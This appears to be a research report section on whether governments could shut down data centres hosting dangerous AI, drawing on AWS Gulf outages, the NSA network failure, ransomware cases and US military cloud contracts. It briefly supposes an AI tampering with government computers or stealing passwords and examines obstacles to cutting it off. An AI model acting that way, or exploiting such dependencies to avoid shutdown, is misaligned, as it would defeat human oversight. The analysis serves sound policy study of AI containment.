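Most customers nevertheless got their systems running again, according to AWS. Most in Bahrain had left before the region went down, and most in the UAE had restored backups in other regions or copied data that they could still reach. AWS gave no numbers, and "most customers" could leave out a few large ones. Its account still suggests that customers took the first zone's failure as a warning. Those in Bahrain had about three weeks between AWS's first advice to copy data out and the second disruption.

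### What happened to Bahrain's public services

Bahrain should have been unusually exposed. According to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar, a 2025 post on the AWS website put more than 85% of the government's workload in the cloud. That figure comes from a supplier describing a showcase customer, and it does not show how much of the work ran in the Bahrain region. By November 2026 Bahrain offered 95% of its government services online, according to Biometric Update's *Bahrain weighs private role in digital ID*, so citizens could in principle do most of what they needed with the state from a phone, and could lose that access if the servers failed.

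The one clear report of public services failing comes from Bahrain. On 24 March, the day after the second disruption, AFP journalists there could not reach the government's portal for online procedures or several other services, according to The Peninsula. The main telecommunications company apologised to customers for a "technical problem" of its own. AFP did not establish that AWS caused every one of these failures, though the timing makes it likely that AWS caused the portal's.

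The public accounts found so far end on that day. They don't cover how long the portal was down, which ministries lost data or how the government moved its systems. Local notices in Arabic may well cover some of this, so the lack of reports doesn't prove that services came back quickly.

A few indirect signs suggest the government kept working. On 19 March, between the two disruptions, the head of Bahrain's Information & eGovernment Authority (iGA) toured the identity card centre in Isa Town. iGA's *Committed to Ensuring Business Continuity in serving the Citizens and Residents* (2026) described staff there handling identity cards, birth and death certificates and changes of address in person. If they were issuing cards, the population register must have been running somewhere. But a press release about an official visit is weak evidence, and the visit came before the worse of the two failures.

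In October 2026 the authority renewed its agreement with Computer World, AWS's approved partner for government customers in Bahrain, according to TradeArabia's *Bahrain's iGA signs strategic deal with Computer World* (2026). The country still aims to put every government service online by the end of 2027. Bahrain would probably have been more reluctant to keep the same supplier if it had spent months without access to its own records, so it seems more likely that it moved its important systems abroad in time, as AWS had urged its customers to do.

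### Laws that keep data in the country

AWS told customers who were moving their systems out of the Gulf to pick a region on another continent that suited their "latency and data residency requirements", according to Pingoru's copy of the status log. Latency is the delay in sending data over a distance. Data residency requirements are laws or contract terms that specify the country where an organisation must keep its data. Governments adopt them partly so that foreign courts and intelligence services can't easily reach their citizens' records. A 2019 UAE law, for example, forbids health providers to store patients' data abroad, except in cases that the health ministry defines.

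The UAE law restricts the copies of data that clinics can keep abroad, which conflicts with AWS's advice to move to another region. AWS has one region in the UAE and one in Bahrain, so a customer that wanted to leave a damaged region and stay with AWS had to send its data to another country. A clinic could legally keep a second copy in another zone in the UAE, but the strikes hit two zones at once, and only a copy farther away, such as on another continent, would have survived.

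An organisation in that position could look for another company's data centre in the same country, go back to running its own servers or ask for an exemption. The first two take time, because engineers have to rebuild any system that relies on Amazon's own database or storage services. An exemption needs only a decision by the government that made the rule, but in a war somebody still has to notice the problem, draft the order and get it signed. In Bahrain they would have had about three weeks before nobody could copy anything out, with or without an exemption.

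It is unclear how often this happened. AWS did not explain why some Bahraini customers never moved, and many may simply have ignored the warnings. There is apparently no published case of a Gulf ministry losing records because the law stopped it from copying them abroad.

A state that decided to cut off a site itself would be better placed than Bahrain because, if the danger left enough time, it could first lift its own residency rules and let its agencies copy their data. Some states avoid the problem by already keeping copies of their data abroad.

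### A fault in Virginia that reached the British tax authority

On 20 October 2025 a fault in AWS's northern Virginia region disrupted websites and apps in many countries. The buildings were unharmed. Amazon traced the fault to an automatic system that maintains the internet address of one of its databases. The system left the address record empty, so other programs could not find the database, though it was otherwise working. Engineers repaired the record in under three hours, but the fault had caused other failures, and full recovery took about 15 hours.

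HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, was among the organisations affected, and taxpayers had trouble using its online services. A British service can depend on AWS's Virginia region even if its records are in London, because AWS runs some functions for customers worldwide from there, including changes to the permissions that control who may use a system.

Bahrain had a milder version of the same problem. iGA (2025) announced on 23 October that a global cloud disruption, which it did not link to Amazon by name, had caused temporary faults in a few government systems, websites and apps. It reported a full recovery the same day in *Digital Government Services are now operating normally after resolving the technical issue* (2025). Since Amazon had fixed its fault three days earlier, either the Bahraini systems took longer to recover or the authority was slow to post the news.

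The tax outage did little lasting harm, partly because it happened on a Monday in October, when people who could not use the HMRC site could try again the next day. The same fault on 31 January, the deadline for online tax returns, would have caused much more trouble, though HMRC could have waived the penalties for late returns. A government has no similar remedy when an outage delays an ambulance.

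The Virginia case matters mainly because it shows how far a failure can spread. Chan pointed out that earlier software faults at AWS had caused outages around the world, whereas the physical destruction in the Gulf had mostly local effects. The harm from losing a region therefore depends on what other regions rely on it for, as well as on who keeps data in it. If the United States shut down Amazon's Virginia region because of an AI system there, British taxpayers might be among the first affected, and the British government would have had no say in the decision.

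Britain has not moved away from Amazon since. The Home Office, which runs immigration and policing policy, could spend more than £1 billion on its next AWS contract, up from about £450 million for the one it signed in 2023, according to ITPro's *AWS cloud contract could cost Home Office over £1 billion*. The same article reports that AWS holds about three quarters of the British public sector's cloud contracts by value (£1.22 billion of £1.64 billion). The proposed contract adds cloud backups. Backups in another AWS region would help if one region failed, but would be less useful if a shutdown order covered the whole company.

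### The National Security Agency's network

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications for the United States and protects the government's own. Its staff share classified information on an internal network, NSANet, which a CNN report described as essentially a giant classified email system. NSANet failed on Tuesday 17 November 2026, when the United States was at war with Iran and the president was travelling in Asia.

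The outage happened because some NSA systems did not start again as expected after the agency patched them. Researchers using AI tools had found two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of the world's websites. On 21 October the NSA, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency told organisations to install the fixes urgently or take affected systems offline, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. Officials said there was no sign of a cyberattack.

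The NSA changed its instructions to staff several times that day. In the morning it told non-essential employees to arrive at staggered times, by the evening it had returned to normal, and later that night it closed the campus to most of them, according to BolNews' *NSA Classified Network Down, Campus Restricted*. By Wednesday the network was running again but could not take everyone at once. Matishak (2026) reported in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* that logging in put the most strain on it, so managers brought people back in stages. On Friday, after three days of disruption, the agency returned to "normal conditions, with exceptions".

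The NSA said its critical capabilities were fully operational. Officials said several backup networks could carry urgent intelligence to the president's aircraft. A former senior official called the outage "alarming, but likely not crippling" and expected it to affect analysis and reporting more than top-priority needs.

Reports differ on how the outage affected the NSA's site in Georgia, which supports operations in the Middle East. According to NBC Palm Springs' *NSA outage hits key facility for Middle East intel operations*, a republished CNN story, officials there could not use NSANet to talk to colleagues deployed in the region and had to use backups and workarounds. Two sources told Matishak for *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* that the site's intelligence operations were not harmed. These accounts could both be true if the workarounds were effective.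 However, nearly all the sources were anonymous, and officials would have had good reason to play down a weakness in wartime.

One source told CNN that many of the NSA's networks had escaped because they were so old and so heavily "compartmented", meaning that the agency keeps them apart from other systems to limit what a spy could steal. This separation also limited the damage a bad patch could do.

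Separation probably helped the NSA more than the age of its systems did. Four days before its outage, routine maintenance had overwhelmed routers at the Federal Aviation Administration and stopped flights across the country for hours. Those routers were old too, but much of the air traffic control system depended on them. NSANet grew over decades without a plan, and a former official told CNN that replacing it would take too much money and labour. It had failed during upgrades several times before without making the news, so the staff may have had more practice at working around failures than most civil servants.

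### Curry County's police and jail

In 2023 criminals used ransomware, software that locks an organisation's files until it pays, to attack Curry County, Oregon, a small government with few spare systems. The county's emergency centre could still answer 911 calls and talk to officers by radio, according to Pseftis's *When a cyberattack becomes a public safety incident*, which draws on an account by the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

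The county lost computer-aided dispatch, the software that dispatchers use to track calls and choose which officers to send. Officers could not check licence plates, look up warrants or book anyone into the county jail. Jail, juvenile, parole and probation records were unavailable.

A dispatcher can work without the software by writing down addresses, asking over the radio who is nearest and keeping a list on paper. This is slower, and she may lose track on a busy night, but it works. An officer who stops a car has no such substitute for the warrant file, because he can't tell from the driver's name alone that a court wants the driver arrested. A jail needs to know whom it is holding, on what charge and until when, which is probably why bookings stopped even though the cells were still there.

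Dallas, a far larger place, also had a ransomware attack in 2023. Its call takers fell back on procedures they had practised and sent crews out by radio. The city checked about 1,900 police and fire devices before reconnecting them to the dispatch system, and restored its public safety, court and other services in phases. Pseftis cautions against treating the two attacks as equivalent, since their causes and systems differed. Police in both places could still answer calls but worked more slowly and with less information.

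He also warns about machines that keep running when nobody can check them. If a jail's door controls still worked after an attack but staff couldn't verify that the attackers hadn't tampered with them, the commander might restrict movement inside the jail anyway, losing part of a function that had not failed. A government that suspected an AI system of tampering with its computers could face the same choice about systems far from the site it had shut down.

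### Which functions survive, and for how long

The functions that survived were mostly ones that people could carry out by talking to each other. Emergency calls continued in Curry County and Dallas, intelligence officers found other channels, and South Korean doctors reported dangerous diseases by telephone after the Daejeon fire. Counter services may also continue if staff can still reach the records. These functions handle fairly few cases at a time, and a person with a phone and a notepad can do the job straight away, though less well.

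Functions that depend on looking something up did much worse. A warrant check, a jail booking or an application through an online portal needs a particular record, which nobody can improvise. These functions kept working only where a copy was running somewhere else, as with the AWS customers who had moved their systems out of Bahrain in time. Similarly, separate systems stayed up during the NSA outage because the failure did not reach them.

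It is much harder to say how long a government could go on like this. The Virginia fault lasted about 15 hours and the NSA disruption three days. South Korea's disease agency managed without its reporting system for about a month, but it had few cases to handle. Curry County's experience shows what is lost at the start of an outage, but it is weaker evidence of what happens when courts and jails work without records for several months.

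The Gulf outage has lasted longest by far, at more than eight months, but most of AWS's customers there moved their systems to the company's machines in other countries. If a government shut down one region and gave its agencies a few weeks' notice, it could expect them to be able to do the same. If dangerous AI were running in many regions at once, the shutdown might have to include the regions those agencies would otherwise move to.

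## What do the US military and intelligence agencies run in commercial clouds?

If any state has moved essential systems into the clouds of companies that host AI, the United States is likely to have done so, and some of its contracts are public. Amazon has worked for American intelligence agencies since 2013, and in 2022 it won a place on the Pentagon's main cloud contract alongside Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Iran said it had struck Amazon's site in Bahrain because of US military work there.

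### The CIA's copy of Amazon's cloud

The CIA signed its first large cloud contract with Amazon on 14 February 2013. The contract, called C2S (for "commercial cloud services"), could last up to ten years, as Judge Thomas Wheeler noted in *Amazon Web Services, Inc. v. The United States* (2013). GAO's *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013), a ruling on a complaint from the losing bidder, gives a maximum of $600 million for the first period of nearly five years. Nextgov's *Daring Deal* (2014) spreads the same $600 million over the full ten years. GAO's version is probably right because it worked from the CIA's tender documents.

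The CIA calculated that a set of sample orders would cost about $94 million from IBM and $148 million from Amazon. It still chose Amazon, partly because IBM's final bid suggested that its cloud could not automatically add machines when an agency's own software got busy. GAO upheld part of IBM's complaint, but Wheeler let the award stand in October 2013, on the grounds that IBM had never had a chance of winning.

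At the CIA's request, Amazon installed and ran a copy of its public cloud on government premises, instead of hosting the agency's data in its ordinary data centres. Amazon owned and maintained the machines, but they sat behind the intelligence agencies' firewall. The cloud started going live in August 2014, according to Fortune's *Intelligence community loves its new Amazon cloud* (2015), and the CIA intended it for all 17 agencies that then made up the intelligence community. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the country's spy satellites, picked five applications to move, including the administrative software it used to manage its own resources.

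C2S fits the five-step argument badly, because the CIA's machines would still have had power if the government had cut off Amazon's public data centres to stop an AI model. But they might not have run well for long, since Amazon's engineers maintained the hardware and the company kept updating the software. An order that stopped all of Amazon's operations would have left the CIA to run a copy of Amazon's cloud by itself.

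The CIA brought in more suppliers in November 2020. Under the follow-on contract, C2E (Commercial Cloud Enterprise), Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle compete for individual orders over 15 years, according to Washington Technology's *CIA makes awards for intelligence community's next massive cloud contract* (2020). The contract is worth "tens of billions" of dollars, according to procurement documents, but the CIA never disclosed an exact ceiling. The list of winners was also sensitive. Google confirmed its place to Bloomberg Government for *CIA Awards Secretive Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Computing Deal*, but an Amazon spokesperson would not confirm Amazon's.

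When the CIA awarded C2E, Amazon was the only cloud infrastructure company with all the security approvals that the agencies needed for top secret work. It had been the only one for much of the decade, according to Nextgov's *A decade-old risk led to ‘phenomenal partnership’ between AWS and the intel* (2024). Other companies have since put their products on Amazon's top secret region, including Salesforce, which sells software for keeping track of customers. If the agencies lost that region, they would also lose software made by companies that have no cloud hosting contract with the CIA.

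The NSA has a separate $10 billion contract with Amazon, known inside the agency as WildandStormy, to move its data, including signals intelligence (intercepted communications), to a commercial cloud. In December 2024 the agency's chief information officer, Scott Fear, said that the move had been under way for three or perhaps four years and that the NSA was bringing new data centres online. Little else about the contract is public.

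The separation between the NSA's networks limited the damage from its November 2026 outage. If the agency moved all those networks onto one company's cloud platform, a fault in the platform could affect more of them, unless engineers rebuilt the separation inside the cloud. Administrators of the CIA's Amazon cloud can limit each analyst to the files they have permission to see, which protects against leaks but would not keep one agency's systems running when the shared machines stop.

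### From JEDI to JWCC

The Pentagon first tried to buy cloud services from a single company, through a planned $10 billion contract called JEDI (Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure). It scrapped the contract in 2021 after accusations of political interference and a long legal fight (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded the replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The four companies share a ceiling of $9 billion (Copp and O'Brien, 2022, *Pentagon cloud contract to be shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle*). Each company's contract lists the same $9 billion, so adding the four together gives a false total of $36 billion.

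The Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC) lets the military buy directly from cloud companies instead of through resellers. The Pentagon planned to keep its existing clouds, but John Sherman, then its chief information officer, said that none of them offered every classification level everywhere from the United States to the "tactical edge", such as a ship or a small coral atoll (Lopez, 2022, *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability*).

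Some of what the military buys through JWCC is therefore equipment it takes into the field. A device on a ship might keep working for some time after the company's data centre shut down. How long would depend on how often the device needs to connect to the company's systems, which the public descriptions of JWCC don't cover.

### How the military places an order

JWCC is a master agreement under which military organisations place separate orders, called task orders, when they need something. Federal Compass' *HC105023D0004*, a tracker's page on Oracle's contract, describes this arrangement as usual when the government doesn't know in advance how much it will buy or when. On signing, the Pentagon guaranteed each company only $100,000, according to Fierce Network's *Pentagon's JWCC task orders top half a billion dollars*. It "obligates" funds, or legally commits itself to pay, only on individual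 orders, according to a Pentagon statement in CRN's *AWS, Google, Microsoft, Oracle Winners In Pentagon JWCC Contract*.

Suppose an Army office wants to move its vehicle repair records into a cloud. The office takes the request to the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which manages JWCC and runs much of the Pentagon's shared computing, and compares the available services and their costs. Federal rules give every company on a shared contract a fair chance to be considered for each order above $10,000, according to Cognizant's *NASA Solutions for Enterprise-Wide Procurement (SEWP) VI*, a supplier's guide to a similar contract. If Microsoft wins an order worth up to $10 million over five years and the Army commits $2 million for the first year, DISA can report $10 million in orders, while a spending database will show $2 million obligated. Microsoft may have received less than $2 million,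 because it is paid as the Army uses the service.

DISA now takes an average of 45 business days, or about nine weeks, to award an order. That could be a long wait for an office that had lost its cloud and had no other contract in place.

### Security levels

JWCC covers unclassified, secret and top secret work. Officials classify information as secret if its release could seriously damage national security, and as top secret if the damage could be exceptionally grave. The Pentagon also gives each cloud an "impact level" based on the information it may hold. Level 5 is for sensitive unclassified defence information and Level 6 is for secret information, according to Biometric Update's *Pentagon seeks new identity system as modernization gaps persist*. The companies had to build separate environments for the higher levels because their ordinary customers had no use for such environments.

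According to MeriTalk (2025), a Pentagon official said in 2025 that about half the value of JWCC orders was for unclassified work, about 30% for classified and 10% for top secret. These shares add up to only about 90%. DISA's JWCC manager, Alee Long, said in 2026 that most of the work was at Levels 5 and 6. This is consistent with those shares if much of the unclassified half is sensitive.

The levels are a poor guide to what a shutdown would disrupt, because officials set them according to the harm a leak would do. Nobody might miss a top secret archive of old intelligence reports for a month, while a base could need an unclassified schedule of fuel deliveries every morning.

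### Money ordered and money committed

The totals that DISA officials have given for JWCC orders have risen fast. MeriTalk and DefenseScoop's *Pentagon officials gearing up for JWCC Next enterprise cloud program solicitation* both reported that one official put them at more than $3 billion on 7 August 2025. Perez, also writing for MeriTalk, gave more than $3.9 billion by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. The two figures are compatible because they are almost two months apart and agencies often rush to place orders before a fiscal year ends.

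AFCEA's *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud* (2026), a conference report from a defence trade association, differs from the other sources. It quotes Long as saying that more than 200 orders had a life-cycle value of "just over $7 million". This must be a slip or a misprint for $7 billion, because $7 million would average about $35,000 an order, and one order alone is worth nearly $400 million. In MeriTalk's *DISA’s Marshall Says Unified Cloud Marketplace Will Expand DOD Cloud Access*, Jeff Marshall, who heads the DISA directorate that oversees JWCC, gave the total as just over $7.2 billion for 205 orders.

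The government would pay the $7.2 billion if it kept every order running to the end. It has committed much less so far.

| Date | Orders placed | Full value of the orders | Money obligated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2023 | About 30 | – | Under $180 million |
| Early 2024 | Nearly 48 | Over $600 million | – |
| June 2025 | – | $2.0 billion | $354 million |
| August 2025 | – | Over $3 billion | – |
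| September 2025 | – | Over $3.9 billion | – |
| June 2026 | 205 | Just over $7.2 billion | – |
| September 2026 | – | – | About $1 billion |

The December 2023 figure comes from a Washington Post analysis, reported by SiliconANGLE, which found that purchases had used less than 2% of the $9 billion ceiling. The Post used the government's public spending database, so it probably counted obligations. The June 2025 row comes from *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC)*, a page on HigherGov, a commercial site that tracks federal contracts. The September 2026 figure comes from GovTribe, another tracker, as quoted in Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026).

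The trackers' figures conflict. Sweetspot's *JWCC* gives $743.9 million obligated to all four companies, apparently in mid-2026, while HigherGov gives $791.9 million for Amazon alone in August and GovTribe gives $564 million for Amazon. The difference may come partly from timing, because the Pentagon withholds the details of new awards for up to 90 days for security reasons. The trackers may also count differently. HigherGov's page on Amazon also lists $1.5 billion as obligated, apparently because that figure includes money for work the military has approved but not yet fully funded.

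These disagreements make little difference because the gap between orders and commitments is so large. On GovTribe's figures, the government had committed about a seventh of the $7.2 billion. If HigherGov is right about Amazon, and Amazon's share of the total is the 55% that GovTribe reports, the government had committed about $1.4 billion, or a fifth. None of these sources gives the amount the government has paid.

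A billion dollars over almost four years is about $270 million a year, or less than 3% of the annual federal cloud spending that GAO recorded. The military also has other ways to buy from these companies. A social media post displayed beside Lopez's article announces a separate $9.7 billion Pentagon contract with Dell for Microsoft services, and describes the contract as a way of combining existing budgets. JWCC's figures therefore understate how much the armed forces rely on commercial providers, but it is unclear by how much.

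### Four companies in practice

Two of the four companies on the contract have received most of the money, so the military is more dependent on them than it would be if the work were spread evenly. According to GovTribe's figures, Amazon has 55% of the obligations, Microsoft has 28%, and Google and Oracle share the remaining 17%. Amazon's share of the full value of orders is probably similar, since HigherGov puts its orders at up to $4.3 billion.

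The Missile Defense Agency placed one of the largest orders. It awarded Amazon $397.6 million for two and a half years of cloud services, and Amazon was the only bidder, according to OrangeSlices AI's *AWS awarded $398M Missile Defense Agency (MDA) Cloud Environment Off-Premise Segment 2* (2026). The order covers storage, databases, AI tools and systems for passing data between networks with different levels of secrecy. These services will handle work from Level 5 up to top secret work open only to specially cleared people.

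The notice gives no reason why Google, Microsoft and Oracle didn't bid. The words "Segment 2" suggest that the order continues earlier work. If Amazon did that work too, the agency may have built its systems around Amazon's own tools, and a rival's bid would have had to include the cost of rebuilding them. Amazon's long lead in top secret hosting probably also helped it. A rule that gives four companies a fair chance doesn't ensure that more than one will bid. If the Missile Defense Agency lost Amazon, it could not assume that another company had a replacement ready.

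In December 2025 the Navy announced orders to Google and Oracle for work up to secret level, including "air-gapped" systems, which have no connection to outside networks (Gamboa and Nguyen, 2025, *Department of the Navy Awards Cloud Computing Task Orders for Google Cloud*). In June 2026 its cloud office announced orders to all four companies, one large order each. DVIDS, the military's news service, reported that the Navy wanted bigger discounts and more competition, and hoped to reduce "single point dependencies", where the loss of one supplier stops everything.

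The Navy's four orders should help only partly if a shutdown hits one company. If a ship maintenance system runs only on Google's cloud and the government cuts Google off, the Navy can move the system to Oracle under its existing order and skip the nine weeks of contracting. But it still has to copy the data, which it may no longer be able to reach, and rebuild whatever depended on Google's tools. Running each system with two companies would avoid most of that, but the Navy has said the people in charge of each mission can pick the service that suits them best, which sounds more like one company per system.

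### The successor contract

JWCC's ordering period ends on 7 December 2027, according to HigherGov, and work under it can continue until 8 June 2028, according to GovConWire's *AWS, Google, Microsoft, Oracle Awarded $9B DOD JWCC Cloud Contract*. DISA planned to replace JWCC with JWCC Next. In August 2025, DISA expected to ask for bids in early 2026 and choose the winners early in the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

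That timetable has slipped by most of a year. By May 2026 DISA had renamed the plan the JWCC Unified Cloud Marketplace, according to an official notice reproduced by FedOps. Users will see one marketplace with three tiers, backed by two contracts. The first, Core, is for "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest clouds. The second, Premier, will cover smaller cloud companies, software sellers and newcomers that have not yet finished the Pentagon's security checks.

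DISA published the final request for Core bids in September 2026, with a ceiling of $21.6 billion over up to ten years. Only American hyperscalers could compete, according to MeriTalk's *DISA Opens Bidding on $21.6B UCM Core Cloud Contract*, and their bids were due by 6 October. Marshall had projected an award between July and September 2027. If DISA meets that date, the award will come only a few months before it can no longer place orders under JWCC. DISA expects to request Premier bids in the first quarter of 2027 and make awards in the third.

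The new ceiling is more than twice JWCC's $9 billion, but a ceiling is a weak predictor of spending. By GovTribe's count, the military has committed only about a ninth of the $9 billion. The full value of JWCC orders rose from $3.9 billion to $7.2 billion in about nine months, which is a better reason to expect growth. If that value counts against JWCC's ceiling, orders had used four-fifths of it by June 2026, with 18 months of ordering left.

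Two of the requirements could reduce the harm from a shutdown. Core's list of tasks for the companies includes data transfer and portability, which should make it easier to move systems between clouds. The draft requirements also asked for AI tools that work at every classification level and where connections are poor or blocked by an enemy, according to MeriTalk's *DISA Rebrands JWCC Next as Unified Cloud Marketplace*. A system designed to keep working when an enemy jams its link to the data centre should also work, at least for a while, when its own government cuts off the data centre. The companies have yet to deliver either requirement under the new contract.

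### How much would stop without the cloud?

The contracts show that the military and intelligence agencies keep sensitive and secret material in commercial clouds, but not how many weapons, command or intelligence systems would stop without them. The published orders list storage, databases and support, and usually describe the work only broadly. The Missile Defense Agency's order, for example, covers research, development and testing, a programme called Next-Generation Missile Defense, and the agency's "mission sets". From that description, the cloud might hold only test results and simulations, in which case engineers would lose weeks of work in a shutdown. Soldiers might also use it to track incoming missiles, in which case the loss could be catastrophic.

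Spending is also a poor guide to how much the military depends on a system. A huge archive of satellite pictures could cost far more to store than a small program that passes orders to units in the field, but the military could do without the archive for much longer. The orders for cloud services don't show which systems have a second copy elsewhere. South Korea had a graded list of the systems at Daejeon, though it was incomplete. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a similar list, and it would have good reasons not to, since an enemy could use one to choose targets.

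Officials' remarks suggest that the US military and intelligence agencies depend heavily on commercial clouds. When the Pentagon awarded JWCC, Sherman said it would particularly help Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which aims to connect sensors and commanders across all the armed forces. The CIA's chief information officer said in 2024 that the agency would not be where it was without Amazon. But Sherman was describing a plan, and the CIA official was speaking at Amazon's conference. Long said that her team had joined the Pentagon's cyber defence command in tabletop exercises, where staff talk through an imagined crisis, and that these had made the cloud more resilient. The results of those exercises would be much better evidence than any contract of the harm a shutdown would do, but they are not public.

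### The Pentagon's own data centres

The Pentagon also keeps many systems in its own data centres, which made up more than a third of the federal total in 2021. According to Perez, DISA runs ten of the Pentagon's centres, in the United States and abroad, along with a private cloud called Stratus. More than 1,500 people work on DISA's cloud and data centre operations. DISA is installing Stratus at overseas sites for the commands responsible for Europe, the Indo-Pacific and the Middle East, so the military will have some cloud services near the Gulf that don't depend on Amazon's damaged regions.

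Marshall said in 2026 that DISA wanted industry's help with research and experiments but would manage established systems itself, and that the days of giving a company "the keys to the kingdom" were over. He said DISA was aiming for a mixture of traditional hosting, private cloud and commercial cloud, and would help each military customer choose between them.

DISA does not seem to have published which systems run in its ten centres, so it is impossible to tell whether the most important ones stayed there. If the Pentagon had to do without commercial clouds for several weeks, those centres would be an obvious place to move its most urgent work. They would need enough spare machines, and engineers would have to adapt any software that relied on Amazon's or Microsoft's tools. South Korea took about three months to do similar rebuilding after the Daejeon fire.

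## Do government systems share buildings with advanced AI?

The four companies on the Pentagon's main cloud contract also run advanced AI, but the five-step argument works only if government systems depend on the sites where that AI runs. No government seems to have published which of its systems are in which commercial buildings, so outsiders can't count the overlap. But the companies publish how they lay out their clouds, which is enough to work out where an overlap is likely and how much harm it would do.

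### Five kinds of sharing

Suppose a pensions agency rents servers from a company that also runs a dangerous AI model. The agency and the model might have only the company in common, or they might also share a control plane, a region, a building or a power supply.

If the same company hosts a government pension system and advanced AI in different buildings, the state can cut off the AI's site without disrupting pensions. The pension agency would have a problem only if the state stopped the whole company, or perhaps if the company's engineers were too busy at the AI's site to fix a fault elsewhere.

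A shared control plane creates a weaker link than one might expect, because servers that are already running don't need it. They can restart after a reboot without it, according to AWS's design paper on containing failures, which calls this "static stability". If the state cut off the site that housed the control plane, the agency could probably go on paying pensions. But it could not add servers for the week annual statements go out, or replace any that broke. The advice on AWS re:Post, the company's customer help site, is to set up spare servers in advance instead of relying on the control plane in an emergency.

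Analysts at theCUBE Research concluded that spreading a system over several zones did not protect customers during the October 2025 fault in Virginia, because the zones depended on the same control plane and the same method of looking up internet addresses.

Sharing a region is more serious. If the state cut off only the zone that ran the AI, an agency with copies in other zones might still have to compete with other customers for the remaining servers. If the state cut off the whole region, the agency could restore its system elsewhere only if it had planned ahead, because AWS does not copy a customer's data to another region unless the customer sets this up.

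An agency in the same building as the AI shares its cooling, generators and network links. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quoted in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026), said that an attacker can take a data centre fully offline by knocking out some of its chillers. A government that shut down the cooling would also take everyone in the building offline. The agency's systems would stay online only if the order covered just the racks running the AI.

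If the grid operator switches off a substation to stop an AI, everything else that substation feeds also loses power, such as a hospital or the pensions agency's own offices. AWS designs its zones to draw on independent substations, so losing one substation should affect at most one zone. Cutting the grid supply is also a poor way to stop an AI, because large data centres have backup generators. The AI might keep running for hours or days while its neighbours had no electricity.

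Companies are building some new campuses very close to power stations. In November 2026 Amazon broke ground on a site of up to nine buildings in Wheatfield, Indiana, half a mile from a generating station and on land it bought from the local utility (Butler 2026, *Amazon AWS Breaks Ground On $7BN Data Center In Indiana*). It is unclear whether the station will supply the campus directly. If it does, cutting off the station could also affect the utility's other customers.

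### Ordinary commercial regions

Ordinary cloud regions host AI hardware. AWS planned to put more than a million Nvidia GPUs, the chips that run most advanced AI models, into its cloud regions starting in 2026, according to Fierce Network's *AWS massively upsizes its Nvidia GPU order*. Amazon's planned campus in Montgomery County, Missouri, will support both ordinary cloud computing and AI, according to *Amazon Announces Multibillion-Dollar Data Center in Missouri* (Ray, 2026), a small website's summary of the company's announcement.

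However, a region is much larger than a building. Amazon has dozens of owned and leased buildings in Loudoun, Fairfax and Prince William counties in Virginia, according to Butler. An agency could rent servers there for years without sharing a building with AI chips.

Google puts some of its AI hardware in a different city from the rest of their cloud region. Google Cloud's *AI Zones* lists two such zones, one in Austin that belongs to the Dallas region, nearly 200 miles away, and one in Lincoln, Nebraska, that belongs to the region in Council Bluffs, Iowa. Google recommends ordinary zones for work that isn't AI and limits the creation of machines without AI chips in the AI zones. Its software doesn't normally place work in AI zones unless the customer chooses them. A pensions system in Google's Dallas region is therefore very unlikely to be running beside the AI in Austin.

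The separation is only partial, since each AI zone has a "parent" among the region's ordinary zones. The two share a software update schedule and sometimes infrastructure, so Google advises customers not to use one as the backup for the other. Its warning is mainly about problems in the parent spreading to the AI zone. Cutting off the AI zone should do less harm to the parent, but that would depend on which infrastructure they share. Only two of these zones are listed, so Google probably also runs a good deal of AI elsewhere.

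Government systems also run in ordinary regions. The clearest example is Bahrain, whose government portal failed the day after the second disruption to AWS's region there. British examples are HMRC, which the Virginia fault disrupted, and the Home Office. Neither could use AWS GovCloud, Amazon's US government cloud, because AWS checks at sign-up that customers are American entities. Unless Amazon has built something private for them, their AWS systems must run in regions that also serve shops and banks.

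The United States has government regions, but its agencies don't use them for everything. According to a blog post by the IT company Daymark, Microsoft sells American public bodies a version of its email and office software called GCC (Government Community Cloud), which runs on Azure, Microsoft's ordinary commercial cloud. This is weak evidence, because Daymark is a supplier and named no agency. If Daymark is right, shutting down commercial Azure sites could leave some American officials without their email and documents, as happened to South Korean officials after the Daejeon fire.

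A system's sensitivity is a poor guide to where it runs. Microsoft says that both ordinary Azure and Azure Government are authorised at FedRAMP High, the strictest level for unclassified systems. For Azure Government, Microsoft also promises to store customers' data in the United States and limit access to screened Americans. An agency that didn't need those promises could put a very important system in an ordinary region and still meet the federal security rules.

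### Government regions

AWS GovCloud has two regions, one in the western United States that opened in 2011 and one in the east that opened in 2018. They are physically isolated from all other AWS regions, according to AWS's guide to the service. Only vetted US citizens may administer them, and ordinary AWS logins don't work there. Amazon treats GovCloud as a separate "partition", a group of regions with its own system for identifying users. Accounts and servers in one partition can't communicate directly with those in another, according to a June 2026 AWS post for public-sector customers.

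If the state cut off every ordinary AWS region to stop an AI, GovCloud should keep running, though it has a few links to ordinary AWS. AWS bills every GovCloud account through an ordinary AWS account, which is also the only place where the customer can see its activity and usage reports. Agencies would lose those reports, but Amazon seems very unlikely to switch off the Justice Department's servers over a billing failure during a national emergency.

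Links inside GovCloud matter more, because both regions depend on one control plane for managing users' permissions. According to AWS's documentation, it is in the western region. If the state cut off that region, users in the east should still be able to log in, because each region checks permissions with its own equipment. But administrators in the east could not add users or take away anyone's access, as they would need to if the government suspected that an AI had stolen passwords.

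GovCloud's partition protects it from trouble elsewhere, but also limits where its customers can copy data with AWS's tools. The tools for copying between regions work only within a partition, so an agency in one GovCloud region can use them to copy data only to the other. If the AI were running in both regions, the agency would need to have already arranged a copy somewhere else.

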